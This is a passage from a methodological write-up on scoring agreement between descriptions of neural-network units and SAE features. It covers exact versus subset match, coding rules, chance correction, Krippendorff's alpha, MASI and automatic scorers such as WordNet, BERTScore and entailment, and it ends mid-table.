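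HyperLex has many borderline cases. With scores rescaled to 0–10, "cat" scores 10 as a type of animal, "crab" 7.27 and "plant" 0.13. "Rabbit" scores 5.83 as a type of food and "climber" 5.00 as a type of person, so any cutoff near the middle will lead to some arbitrary decisions.

Raters also found direction harder to judge than the set definition suggests. Where WordNet places one word directly under another, the pair averaged 7.86 in the right order and 4.75 in reverse, although a strict reader would give the reversed pair zero. For verbs, the averages were 7.49 and 6.45. This confusion doesn't affect subset match, but it would matter to anyone recording *which* description was broader.

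Similarity scores also shouldn't be used to measure subsumption, or vice versa. "Mouse" and "rat" score 7.78 out of 10 in SimLex-999, which rates similarity, but 2.22 in HyperLex, which rates subsumption. They are co-hyponyms, two kinds of rodent, so the pair fails both exact match and subset match.

### Disagreement over vague words

Two judges can disagree without either being wrong. Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen (2020), in *Would you describe a leopard as yellow?*, studied this with statements about how a property relates to a thing, for example that it is typical of the thing, rare or impossible. About ten people marked each statement as true or false. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

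Sommerauer and colleagues then judged 154 of the statements themselves. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.51 before discussion and 0.72 afterwards, and they never settled 23 of them. They also marked where they expected other people to disagree for good reasons, such as a vague property (the colour of a leopard), an ambiguous word ("hot" chutney may be warm or spicy) or specialised knowledge (whether carrots can be red).

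Workers agreed less on statements where the researchers had expected disagreement, with an alpha of 0.16, compared with 0.23 on the other statements. But the difference is small, and the two sets of statements differed in size and in their mix of true and false answers. Agreement was poor even on statements that were supposed to be clear, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. Some statements were also hard to understand, such as the claim that an arrow can fly "as most or all other things similar to (a/an) arrow fly".

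The majority answer was reliable even though agreement between individual workers was low. After removing workers who contradicted themselves unusually often, the researchers found that the majority answer matched their own with a score of 0.88 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

The same vagueness affects comparisons between descriptions. Whether "yellow animals" covers "leopards" depends on whether leopards count as yellow, and two careful judges may disagree about that. Subset match has this problem too, because a judge needs to know where the wider category ends to decide whether it contains the narrower one. Descriptions of language-model features often contain words with no sharp boundary, such as "formal" or "negative", so judges will probably disagree about them more often than about "wing" and "open wing".

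### A human check on 40 SAE features

There is little evidence about how people judge relations between descriptions of real units. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two researchers with SAE experience independently label 40 features. The two chose the same relation label for 70.0% and made the same pass-or-fail decision for 92.5%. The labels mean something different from those in a strict-versus-lenient comparison, although the gap resembles the lower agreement that strict comparisons produce.

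Liu and colleagues describe each feature from two sides. The input description says what text activates it. The output description says which words become more likely when the researchers change the feature's activation artificially. In their running example, a feature responds to "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". The relation label compares these two descriptions *of the same feature*:

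- **Equivalent** means that both sides express the same core concept.
- **Shift** means that they express different concepts with a meaningful connection, as with cats and affectionate words.
- **Break** means that the evidence supports both descriptions but no connection between them.

None of the labels means that one description covers the other. A feature that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" counts as Equivalent, although mortar is one kind of construction material. A feature that responds to legal citations and promotes "Code" and "statutes" counts as Shift. A feature passes if the annotator rates the plausibility of a separate explanation of how its two sides connect at least 4 out of 5, not on the basis of merged labels.

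The check therefore provides no evidence about exact match or subset match. The two annotators chose different labels for 12 of the 40 features, which suggests that experts find it hard to sort relations in meaning into types, even with written definitions. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.576 for the three labels and 0.826 for pass or fail, so the lower agreement on labels isn't just a result of having more options. Both figures are rough because they come from only 40 features and two annotators.

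In the same study, 70.7% of the 215 features with well-supported descriptions on both sides were Shift or Break. A language model helped assign these labels and the researchers reviewed them, so the exact share is uncertain. But if it is roughly right, a describer who looks at what activates a feature and one who looks at what it promotes will often write different descriptions, and both can be correct. Some Neuronpedia descriptions use only activating examples, while others also draw on promoted words, so comparing the two kinds could produce a low agreement score even if neither description is wrong.

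### Where the gap between the scores comes from

Differences in word choice should add almost nothing to the gap between exact and subset match, because synonyms pass both. They affect exact match only if the judge misses a synonym or treats it as a broader or narrower term. The results of Furnas and colleagues show that they would matter a great deal if the scorer counted only identical words.

Differences in level of detail probably explain most of the gap in the bird study. Research on preferred levels would predict pairs such as "wing" and "open wing". But some of the pairs that pass only subset match involve parts or lists, such as "Eye" with "Head and Wing", and may arise because people attended to different areas of the same heat map. The published scores don't separate these cases, so the share of the gap due only to level of detail is unknown.

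The researchers compared names only after matching groups that shared maps, so both scores leave out most cases where people saw different things. People in ManyNames sometimes named the wrong object even when a red box marked the right one, and a heat map has no such clear edge. The 98% subset score is high partly because the matching had already removed many of these disagreements.

The naming research gives no reason to expect 98% for units in general. Bird parts have familiar names, and people can usually see where one part ends. For unfamiliar things, people have to improvise. In one experiment that *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (2024) draws on, participants were asked what they would call 64 strange objects and gave answers such as "a plastic object with red stuff on top". A second person might mention the shape instead, and the two descriptions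 would overlap without either covering the other. Many language-model features also lack an established name, so both scores would probably be lower for them. The gap between the scores could also be smaller, because fewer of the mismatches would be differences in level.

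## Scoring with human judges: the rule, the coding and the correction for chance

The bird-classifier scores are hard to interpret because nobody reported how the names were judged or how often unrelated names would have matched. A new study can avoid both problems by using a written judging rule and scoring extra pairs of unrelated descriptions. The procedure below assumes that two describers, each either a person or an automatic method, have described the same units.

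### Preparing the pairs

1. Pair up the two descriptions of each unit, remove any sign of who or what wrote them, and randomise which comes first.
2. Make shuffled pairs by combining one describer's description of a unit with the other describer's description of a different unit.
3. Mix the real and shuffled pairs together without telling the judges which are which.
4. Have two or more judges code every pair, working alone from written instructions.
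5. Have them record how the two descriptions relate and which is wider, instead of a yes or no.
6. Compute exact match and subset match from those codes.

Hiding the source matters most when a person wrote one description and a model wrote the other, because a judge may trust one source more. Judges who know that two descriptions belong to the same unit may also look for a way to read them as agreeing. If shuffled pairs are mixed in, judges extend the same generosity to pairs that have no reason to match, so it can be measured.

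Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, summarise the usual advice, which is to use at least three judges, choose them by stated criteria and fix the instructions in advance. They warn against relying on long-term collaborators, who may agree because they know what the research is for. Judges also lose their independence if they discuss hard cases while coding. They can meet afterwards to settle the final codes, but reliability can be measured only from the codes they gave separately.

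Instructions rarely work the first time, so it makes sense to pilot them. Siddharthan, Cherbuin and colleagues (2018) did this in *WordNet-feelings* when sorting word senses into kinds of feeling. Two or more people independently labelled every sense of 20 random words, and the researchers examined the disagreements and revised the categories and guidelines. They repeated this until they were confident that further changes wouldn't resolve the remaining disagreements. Some categories disappeared in the process, as when they merged pleasure and pain into one. Judges of descriptions can use the same cycle, as long as the final scores come from new pairs coded after the rule has stopped changing.

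Recording which description is wider takes little extra effort and can reveal what neither score shows. Suppose 30 pairs pass only subset match. If the model's description is wider in 27 of them, the model is writing generic descriptions. If it is wider in 15, the describers just vary in how much detail they give.

Judges who choose among several relations might behave differently if asked only whether a pair matches, which is a reason for caution about computing both scores from one coding. Artstein and Poesio likewise say that merging categories after the fact is not equivalent to running a study with fewer categories. Still, one coding is probably the better choice here, because it guarantees that any gap between the two scores comes from the rule and not from a change of task.

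### The coding rule

Judges first need to know what counts as an input, such as a marked image region, a whole photograph or a word in its context. They can then answer three questions about descriptions A and B.

| Does any input fit A but not B? | Does any fit B but not A? | Does any fit both? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | same |
| yes | no | yes | A wider |
| no | yes | yes | B wider |
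| yes | yes | yes | overlap |
| yes | yes | no | separate |

Exact match counts only "same" as agreement, while subset match also counts "A wider" and "B wider". For each "yes", the judge should write down the input they had in mind, which makes it much easier to see why two judges disagreed. These inputs should be ordinary ones from the collection being studied. Otherwise a determined judge could separate almost any two descriptions, including "sofa" and "couch".

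These questions don't settle every case. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues accepted a pair under the subset rule if one name seemed to describe a subset of the other, which leaves the difficult pairs to the judge's instinct. A written rule should decide them beforehand, for example like this:

| Case | Example | Code | Exact match | Subset match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | "sparrow" / "bird" | B wider (kind) | no | yes |
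| Part | "eye" / "head" | B wider (part) | no | report with and without |
| Co-hyponyms | "sparrow" / "penguin" | separate | no | no |
| List with an extra item | "beak" / "beak or claw" | B wider (list) | no | yes |
| Broad but clear | "tail" / "part of a bird" | B wider (kind) | no | yes |
| Too vague to place | "tail" / "various details" | unclear | no | no |

Parts need their own code because the three questions classify "eye" and "head" as "separate" for marked regions, and many people would reject that answer. With the extra code, a reader who considers "eye" and "head" compatible can count them, and a stricter reader can leave them out. Lists also get their own code, so that readers can tell a missing trigger from a broader word.

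A study can give near misses such as "sparrow" and "penguin" partial credit, explained below, but it shouldn't count them as subset matches.

Broad and vague descriptions can look alike, but a judge can tell what a broad one applies to. "Part of a bird" is so broad that it is nearly useless for describing a unit in a bird classifier, yet a judge can easily say what it covers. "Various details" is vague because nobody can say what it applies to. The study should count vague descriptions as failures under both rules and report how many there were, because dropping them would reward describers for writing nothing definite.

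#### Reading "and"

Lists joined by "and" are the hardest case because they can be read in two ways. For example, "wing and eye" can mean an area made up of both parts or a requirement that both be visible.

| What the marked region shows | "wing" | "wing and eye" as an area | "wing and eye" as a demand for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a wing only | fits | fits | does not fit |
| an eye only | does not fit | fits | does not fit |
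| a wing and an eye | fits | fits | fits |

"Wing and eye" is broader than "wing" if it names an area and narrower if it requires both parts, so the pair passes subset match either way. For other pairs, the result depends on the reading. If "wing and eye" names an area, it only overlaps with "wing or tail", because an eye alone fits only the first description and a tail alone fits only the second, so the pair fails. If it requires both parts, every region that fits it shows a wing and therefore also fits "wing or tail", so the pair passes. The reading can also change exact match. For example, "wing and eye" means the same as "wing or eye" if it names an area, but not if it requires both parts.

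The rule therefore has to fix one reading of "and" for all pairs. The simplest solution is to ask describers to write "or" for alternatives and "together with" for things that must appear together. For existing descriptions, reading "and" as "either" is a reasonable default for language-model features, where "Python code and legal citations" almost certainly lists two triggers. This default suits the bird study's "Wing and Eye" less well.

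Another option is to split compound descriptions. In *Selective Vision is the Challenge for Visual Reasoning*, Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024) had reviewers separate any machine-written statement about an image that combined several simpler ones. This works well when each trigger can activate the unit on its own. But if a unit fires only when a wing and an eye appear together, splitting the description loses that condition.

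### Correcting for chance

Some descriptions would match even if each described a different unit. The standard correction subtracts this expected agreement and divides by the most that could have been gained over it:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of 1 means that every pair matched, and 0 means that real pairs matched no more often than unrelated ones. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which the raw percentage is misleading. If 95% of items belong to one of two categories, two people who pick categories at random in those proportions will agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

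The correction can matter far more for subset match than for exact match if describers use very broad terms. Suppose that two describers have an exact match of 0.60 and a subset match of 0.90, and that both use the following names with these frequencies:

- Vocabulary 1: "eye" 0.3, "head" 0.3, "wing" 0.2, "wing feather" 0.2
- Vocabulary 2: "part of a bird" 0.5, "eye" 0.2, "wing" 0.2, "tail" 0.1

In vocabulary 1, the chance that two unrelated descriptions match exactly is 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.26. Subset match also counts "eye" with "head" (2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18) and "wing feather" with "wing" (2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08), which raises the chance of a match to 0.52. In vocabulary 2, the chance of an exact match is 0.34. "Part of a bird" covers each of the other three names, so subset match adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, for a total of 0.84.

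| | Observed | Chance, vocabulary 1 | Corrected, vocabulary 1 | Chance, vocabulary 2 | Corrected, vocabulary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Subset match | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

After correction, the looser rule still finds much more agreement with the first vocabulary but loses its advantage with the second, although the observed scores are identical. The difference comes from one catch-all term, "part of a bird". A describer who writes it for half the units gets a subset match on all of them, whatever the other person wrote.

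The coding rule also matters for the first vocabulary, where both subset pairs consist of a part and its whole. If the rule doesn't count parts as subsets, no name in that vocabulary covers another, so the two scores must be equal.

#### Where the expected rate comes from

With a handful of names, researchers can calculate expected agreement from how often each is used, as above. This doesn't work for free sentences, which may all be different. Researchers can instead estimate the chance rate as the share of shuffled pairs that the judges code as matching. With 200 shuffled pairs and a true rate of 0.52, the estimate would usually be within about 0.07 of the true rate.

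The chance baseline depends on which units are shuffled. If a sample contains both bird features and features for legal text, most shuffled pairs will be about different topics and rarely match, so any description that gets the topic right will score well above chance. Shuffling only among the bird features gives a stricter baseline, because describers must agree on more than the unit being about birds. The stricter baseline is more informative if readers already know roughly what the units are about, but a study could easily report both.

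Chance agreement can be calculated from each describer's own distribution of names or from the two distributions pooled. Cohen's kappa, a common form of the correction, keeps them separate, as does shuffling one person's descriptions against the other's. Scott's pi pools them. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when the aim is to learn how well a procedure would work with other people, and they note that the difference is usually small. It could be larger when a person who writes "wing" is compared with a model that writes "avian anatomical structures", so a study of that kind should state which method it used.

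Shuffled pairs can also correct for a lenient judge. Suppose a judge of vocabulary 1 wrongly passes one in ten of the pairs that should fail exact match. The observed score rises from 0.60 to 0.64, but the chance rate also rises, from 0.26 to about 0.33, and the corrected score remains 0.46. The correction doesn't remove the effect of strictness, so a judge who wrongly rejects one in ten of the pairs that should pass lowers the corrected score to 0.40. These calculations assume that judges make mistakes equally often on real and shuffled pairs. The real pairs that fail are probably closer in meaning than the shuffled ones, so the correction won't remove all of the effect of leniency.

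### Partial credit

Exact match gives "wing" and "open wing" nothing, while subset match gives them full marks. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of reliability from the study of media content, allows anything in between. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*_o / *D*_e

*D*_o is the average penalty between descriptions of the same unit, and *D*_e is the average penalty between descriptions drawn from the whole pool. Written out,

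*D*_o = (1/*n*) Σ *o*_ck *δ*_ck  and  *D*_e = (1/(*n*(*n* − 1))) Σ *n*_c *n*_k *δ*_ck

where both sums run over all ordered pairs of descriptions *c* and *k*. Here *n* is the total number of descriptions, *n*_c is how often describers used *c*, and *o*_ck is how often *c* and *k* were given to the same unit. That last count includes each pair in both orders and, if a unit has more than two descriptions, is divided by one less than their number. The penalty *δ*_ck is 0 for identical descriptions and 1 for the worst mismatch. Alpha also works with any number of describers and with missing descriptions.

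In the invented example, 60% of pairs are the same, 30% pass only subset match and 10% fail both. If subsumption has a penalty of one half, *D*_o is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.25. For vocabulary 1, the chance rates are 0.26 for subsumption and 0.48 for failure, so *D*_e is 0.5 × 0.26 + 0.48 = 0.61, and alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.61 = 0.59. The table shows the same calculation for other penalties, assuming a large sample.

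| Penalty for subsumption | Alpha, vocabulary 1 | Alpha, vocabulary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (subset match) | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 1/3 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 1/2 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 2/3 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 1 (exact match) | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Corrected exact match and subset match are the two ends of one scale. The penalty for subsumption matters a great deal for vocabulary 1 but makes almost no difference for vocabulary 2, where subsumption and outright failure are both about 40% rarer in real pairs than in unrelated ones.

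#### MASI

A fixed penalty treats "wing" against "wing or eye" the same as "wing" against a list of 20 parts. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, offers a distance that also considers size. It was designed for labels that are themselves sets, so it suits descriptions that can be written out as lists. For sets *A* and *B*,

distance = 1 − *J* × *M*

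*J* is the Jaccard index, the number of members in both sets divided by the number in either. *M* is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 0 if they are disjoint.

The sets for "wing" and "wing or eye" share one member out of two, so *J* is 1/2. One contains the other, so *M* is 2/3. The similarity is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and the distance is 2/3. The sets for "wing, eye or tail" and "wing, eye or beak" share two members out of four, so *J* is also 1/2. But neither contains the other, so *M* is 1/3, the similarity is 1/6 and the distance is 5/6. For the same proportion of shared members, the similarity is twice as high when one set contains the other as when the two only overlap.

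MASI also gives very little credit to catch-all terms. If "part of a bird" stands for a list of 20 parts, its similarity to "wing" is 1/20 × 2/3, or about 0.03. But the score depends on how many parts someone lists, and a list of five would give 0.13. Kinds also have to be written as lists. "Open wing" and "wing" have no members in common until someone writes "wing" as "open wing or closed wing".

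Researchers can use these distances as the penalties in alpha, for example with *krippendorffsalpha*, an R package that accepts user-defined distance functions. Different programs can give slightly different answers. For example, NLTK, a Python library for language processing, rounds the MASI weights to two decimal places, according to the documentation of a Perl module on MetaCPAN. Differences in the formula have a much larger effect. Artstein and Poesio print MASI as the product of two distances, (1 − *J*) × (1 − *M*), which makes "wing" and "wing or eye" only 1/6 apart instead of 2/3. A study that reports "alpha with MASI" should therefore state its formula.

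#### Choosing the weights

Whether subsumption deserves half credit or two thirds is a judgment that no calculation can settle. It should lose more credit if readers will use the descriptions to predict when a unit fires than if they only want a rough summary. Passonneau similarly argues, about reliability in general, that how much agreement is enough depends on what the data are for.

The choice of distance can have a large effect on alpha. For one set of ratings by four observers, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.743 if all differences count equally, but 0.849 if larger numerical differences count more. Artstein and Poesio had people mark the passage that a pronoun such as "that" refers to. Treating the passages as sets of words gave an alpha of 0.45 with the Jaccard distance and 0.55 with an earlier distance by Passonneau that ignores size. For the same annotations, measures based on the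 position of the passage gave values from 0.122 to 0.998.

Artstein and Poesio conclude that the thresholds many researchers use, 0.8 for good reliability and 0.67 for tentative conclusions, don't apply to weighted measures. Researchers should fix the weights before coding begins and report the unweighted counts for each relation so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Agreement between judges

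Everything so far measures agreement between *describers*, which is how often two descriptions of a unit match. Agreement between *judges* is how often two people give the same pair of descriptions the same code. If one describer writes "rivers" and the other writes "tax law", the describers disagree, but any two judges will agree that the descriptions don't match.

A low describer score is more believable when the judges agree, because otherwise it partly depends on who did the judging. With the two annotators in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, exact match would be 40% if one vote were enough and 22% if both had to agree, a range that a single figure would hide. This assumes that the reported synonyms include every pair that either annotator marked.

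Judges can also agree by chance, so their scores need correcting. In Krippendorff's smallest example, two observers sort ten items into two categories, 0 and 1, and agree on six items. Of their 20 answers, 14 are 0 and six are 1. Alpha is 1 − (19 × 4)/(14 × 6), or 0.095, so 60% agreement is barely better than chance here.

The correction lowers the agreement score sharply when nearly every pair gets the same code, as would happen with a subset score of 98%. Suppose two judges each fail four of 100 pairs under the subset rule, but only two of those pairs in common. They agree on 96% of pairs, but their corrected agreement is about 0.48. Artstein and Poesio defend this behaviour. When one category is rare, the corrected score is close to the share of one judge's rare cases that the other also identified. Here that share is half, so the judges can't reliably identify a failure, even though they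 seldom disagree.

Studies should report judge agreement separately for the full set of codes, the exact decision and the subset decision. Merging codes can only raise the raw percentage, since judges who chose the same relation still agree afterwards. In a study of verb meanings that Artstein and Poesio describe, grouping closely related dictionary senses raised agreement from 71% to 82%. Studies should also calculate judge agreement on the real pairs alone, because many shuffled pairs are obviously unrelated and easy to code.

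None of this shows that the judges are right. Two people with the same misunderstanding of "formal language" will agree about it every time.

### Putting intervals on the scores

A score from 40 or 100 units is an estimate of what a larger sample would show. The bootstrap is the usual way to put an interval on it. For a sample of 100 units, this means drawing 100 at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and recomputing the score. After a few thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the recomputed scores form the interval.

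Each draw should take whole units rather than single pairs, because the ten pairs from a unit's five describers reuse the same five descriptions and aren't ten separate pieces of evidence. Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) resampled whole reports in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, where a language model extracted concepts from 300 accident reports with about a dozen reference concepts each. The best prompting method beat the next by 0.75 percentage points, with an interval from −0.92 to 2.40, so the order of the two could easily be wrong. They compared both methods on the same resampled reports. The gap between exact and subset match should be computed the same way, since both scores come from the same pairs.

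Each shuffled pair involves two units, which complicates resampling. A simple solution is to divide the units at random into groups of two before the study begins. Each group supplies two real pairs and, by swapping descriptions, two shuffled ones. Resampling whole groups keeps these four pairs together and lets the chance rate vary along with the score.

Correcting for chance widens the interval, sometimes greatly. With 100 units, an observed subset match of 0.90 has an interval of about 0.84 to 0.96. Even if the chance rate is known exactly, the corrected score runs from 0.67 to 0.91 for vocabulary 1 and from 0.01 to 0.74 for vocabulary 2. The interval for vocabulary 2 is almost uninformative because its chance rate is 0.84, and dividing by 1 − 0.84 multiplies every error by more than six.

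The interval for agreement between judges is computed from the same resampled units, with all the judges' codes kept for each pair and alpha recomputed for each resample. Neither interval accounts for the choice of people, so a different pair of judges, or one unusual describer among five, could move a score outside its interval. With so few people, the most practical check is to leave each one out in turn and see how much the score changes.

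## Automatic scorers: word taxonomies, text similarity, entailment and language-model judges

People can score a few hundred pairs of descriptions by hand, but scoring every feature of a large SAE requires a program. Most of the programs researchers use come from other areas of language processing, and many cannot record that one description covers the other. Their scores measure neither exact match nor subset match, and it can be hard to tell which they are closer to.

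### Word taxonomies

WordNet groups words that share a meaning into synonym sets, or *synsets*. It links noun synsets to broader ones, so a chain of "is a" links leads from "poodle" to "dog" and eventually to "entity". A scorer can use these links to compare descriptions.

1. Find the synset for each word, choosing a sense if there are several.
2. If both words are in the same synset, code the pair as "same".
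3. If one word's synset lies on the other's upward chain, code that word as wider.
4. Otherwise, code the pair as a failure, and note whether the chains meet at a close common ancestor, as those of "poodle" and "beagle" do at "dog".

This gives all the codes needed for both scores, including direction. WordNet also stores part-whole links separately from "is a" links, so a scorer can give parts their own code.

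The first step causes a lot of the trouble. "Horse" and "knight" are synonyms when both mean the chess piece, so a scorer that accepts a match between any two senses would code them as the same even if one describer meant the animal and the other meant a man in armour. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) handles a similar problem by having a language model choose each word's sense from its sentence before a program follows the upward chain. A one-word description has no surrounding sentence. The unit's top examples could supply the context, but the scorer would then be using more than the two descriptions.

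WordNet also has no entry for most descriptions longer than a word or two. A program can compare the main nouns and assume that an extra adjective narrows the meaning, which works for "open wing" and "wing" but not for "fake flowers" and "flowers". Adjectives and adverbs have no "is a" chains, so a program can't use WordNet to place "forever" under "lasting, enduring, eternal states". WordNet suits short names for objects and their parts, such as those in the bird-classifier study, far better than descriptions of language-model features.

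Some scorers reduce the relation between two synsets in the taxonomy to a single number, such as 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the number of links between them. This number doesn't show whether one synset is an ancestor of the other. A word and its grandparent are two links apart, and so are two words with the same parent, so both pairs score 1/3, even though only the first should pass subset match.

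### Cosine similarity

A text-embedding model turns a word or sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. The usual way to compare two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two descriptions' vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Unlike WordNet, it works for descriptions of any length.

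Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the order of the two vectors, so it can't show which description is broader. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) makes this point about every symmetric measure. No particular cosine value indicates subsumption, either. A score of 0.8 could come from a loose paraphrase, from "poodle" and "dog", or from "poodle" and "beagle".

Co-hyponyms such as "poodle" and "beagle" score highly because embedding models learn largely from the contexts in which words appear. People walk, feed and groom both breeds, so the two words appear in similar sentences and get similar vectors. Two synonyms may even score lower than two co-hyponyms if one synonym is formal and the other is slang.

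Cosine similarity also has a geometric constraint that subset match does not. An embedding that places "poodle" and "beagle" very close to "dog" has to place them fairly close to each other, although no animal is both. If each breed has a cosine of *c* with "dog", the angle between the two breeds is at most twice the angle between either breed and "dog". When *c* is positive, their cosine with each other must therefore be at least 2*c*² − 1, which is about 0.81 if *c* is 0.95.

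The vectors might still contain information about direction that cosine doesn't use. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) tested for this in three language models and a simpler baseline, scoring how well each captured the direction of a relation. The highest score for any relation was 0.18, for the link from a word to a broader one in a LLaMA model, and the paper concludes that the models generally capture direction poorly. This suggests that a small adjustment to cosine is unlikely to fix the problem, though a language model might still answer correctly if asked directly which of two words is broader.

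### BERTScore

BERTScore compares two texts word by word. A language model first gives each word (strictly, each word or word fragment) a vector that depends on its context. Each word in one text is then paired with the most similar word in the other. For a candidate description *x* and a reference description *y*, with vectors scaled to length 1,

*P* = (1/|*x*|) Σ_{*i* in *x*} max_{*j* in *y*} (*x*_i · *y*_j)

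*R* = (1/|*y*|) Σ_{*j* in *y*} max_{*i* in *x*} (*x*_i · *y*_j)

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* and *R* are called precision and recall, but they measure how well the words match and don't depend on when the unit fires. Researchers usually report *F*, which is symmetric.

Comparing *P* with *R* doesn't reveal which description is wider, because BERTScore can detect an extra word but not whether it restricts the description or extends it. Suppose that the candidate is "wing" and the reference is "open wing", and that "wing" has a similarity of 0.9 with "wing" and 0.5 with "open". Then *P* is 0.9, *R* is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7 and *F* is 0.79. The lower *R* shows that the reference contains something extra. If the reference is instead "wing, eye", and "eye" also has a similarity of 0.5 with "wing", all three numbers stay the same, even though "open wing" is narrower than "wing" and "wing, eye"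 is wider.

#### Rescaling against random pairs

Even unrelated English sentences often have a high raw BERTScore, so the useful differences are squeezed into a small part of the scale. Murlidaran, Wang and Eckstein (2021), in *Comparing Visual Reasoning in Humans and AI*, rescaled their scores using the average *b* for randomly paired sentences. The usual formula is

rescaled score = (*F* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

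The rescaling has the same form as the correction for chance. With a baseline of 0.85, for example, raw scores of 0.88 and 0.94 become 0.20 and 0.60. A rescaled score of 0 means two texts are as similar as a random pair, and less similar pairs get negative scores.

Descriptions of units tend to share a style, with openings such as "references to" or "phrases that indicate", so any two of them are more similar than two random sentences from the web. Drawing the random pairs for the baseline from descriptions in the same study would remove much of that effect. Deleting the stock openings before scoring would also help.

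#### Human agreement in the MILAN study

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* used BERTScore to compare the three human descriptions of each unit. The paper's MILAN, an early system for describing units automatically, was trained on such descriptions. The table gives the average agreement between people for each network, and the last column gives MILAN's agreement with people on units held out from its training.

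| Network | Training images | Agreement between people | MILAN with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| AlexNet | Places365 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152 | Places365 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| BigGAN | Places365 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 0.23 | 0.34 |

For DINO, MILAN was trained only on networks of a different design. In the other rows it was trained on 90% of the same network's units and tested on the rest.

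The scores are probably rescaled, since raw scores are rarely this low. If so, 0.23 means that two people's descriptions were on average 23% of the way from a random pair to a perfect match. This doesn't tell us what share of the pairs agreed, because the same average could come from pairs that were all slightly similar or from a mixture of near-identical and unrelated ones.

The published examples show differences that the average leaves out. For one unit, the three people wrote "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". The first two mean the same if birds count as animals, and the third is narrower. For another unit, they wrote "long, thin objects", "brown snakes" and "chains, poles and animals". Brown snakes are long, thin objects, so the first two pass subset match even though they share no words.

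In every row, MILAN's descriptions agree with people's more than people's agree with one another, which is strange if the score measures how good a description is. One likely reason is that MILAN's wording is more typical. Its descriptions averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words in total, while people's averaged about 4.5 words and used about 4,600. A short, common phrase can be fairly close to everyone's description even when those descriptions are far from each other. Scoring MILAN against the closest of the three human descriptions, instead of averaging over all three, would also have raised its score.

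Murlidaran and colleagues found the same pattern in captions for everyday photographs, where they did average over the human references. People's captions scored 0.35 against each other, while those from OSCAR, a captioning model, scored 0.42 against people's. For film scenes that required some understanding of social situations, people scored 0.36 and OSCAR only 0.21. A model that scores higher than people on this measure hasn't necessarily written better descriptions.

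### Entailment in both directions

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Programs for *natural language inference* judge whether one sentence entails another, usually by choosing "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Testing both directions can distinguish two descriptions with the same meaning from a pair in which one covers the other.

| A entails B | B entails A | Relation |
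|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | same |
| yes | no | B wider |
| no | yes | A wider |
| no | no | overlap or separate |

Entailment has to be tested in both directions. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (2026) treats a step up a hierarchy, such as from "man" to "person", as a sign of entailment. It groups steps down, such as from "person" to "man", with contrasts such as "running" and "walking", because neither gives entailment. Testing only from the first term to the second therefore can't separate these two pairs, although "person" and "man" should pass subset match and "running" and "walking" should fail. The reverse test can separate them, because "man" entails "person" but "walking" doesn't entail "running".

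#### The sentence frame

"Dogs" and "animals" are not statements, so a scorer has to put them into sentences before it can test for entailment, and the choice of sentence can reverse the result.

| Frame | "Dogs" version entails "animals" version | "Animals" version entails "dogs" version |
|---|---|---|
| The unit fires only on … | yes | no |
| The unit fires on all … | no | yes |
| The unit fires on all … and on nothing else | no | no |
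| This input shows a … | yes | no |

If a unit fires only on dogs, it fires only on animals. With "all", the entailment runs the other way, because a unit that fires on all animals must fire on all dogs, but one that fires on all dogs may ignore cats. The third frame combines both claims, so neither version entails the other and the pair looks like a complete failure. "Only" is a claim about the description's recall for the unit, and "all" is a claim about its precision.

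"The unit fires on dogs" is the most natural wording but probably the worst choice, because it can mean some, most or all dogs. An entailment model might switch between these meanings from one pair to the next.

The scorer should leave out the unit and compare "this input shows a dog" with "this input shows an animal", because these sentences test subsumption directly. The frame also needs to state what an input is, because the answer for parts such as "eye" and "head" depends on it. For whole photographs, the frame could be "this photograph shows an eye", and for marked regions, "this marked region shows only an eye". For a language-model feature, it could be "the highlighted word refers to a river" or "this passage is about rivers", depending on how the feature fires.

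#### Errors that create a gap

An entailment model can still be unreliable with the right frame, and its errors affect the two scores differently. Exact match needs a "yes" in both directions, while subset match needs only one. Suppose a model gets each direction right 90% of the time, with independent errors.

| True relation | Passes exact match | Passes subset match |
|---|---|---|
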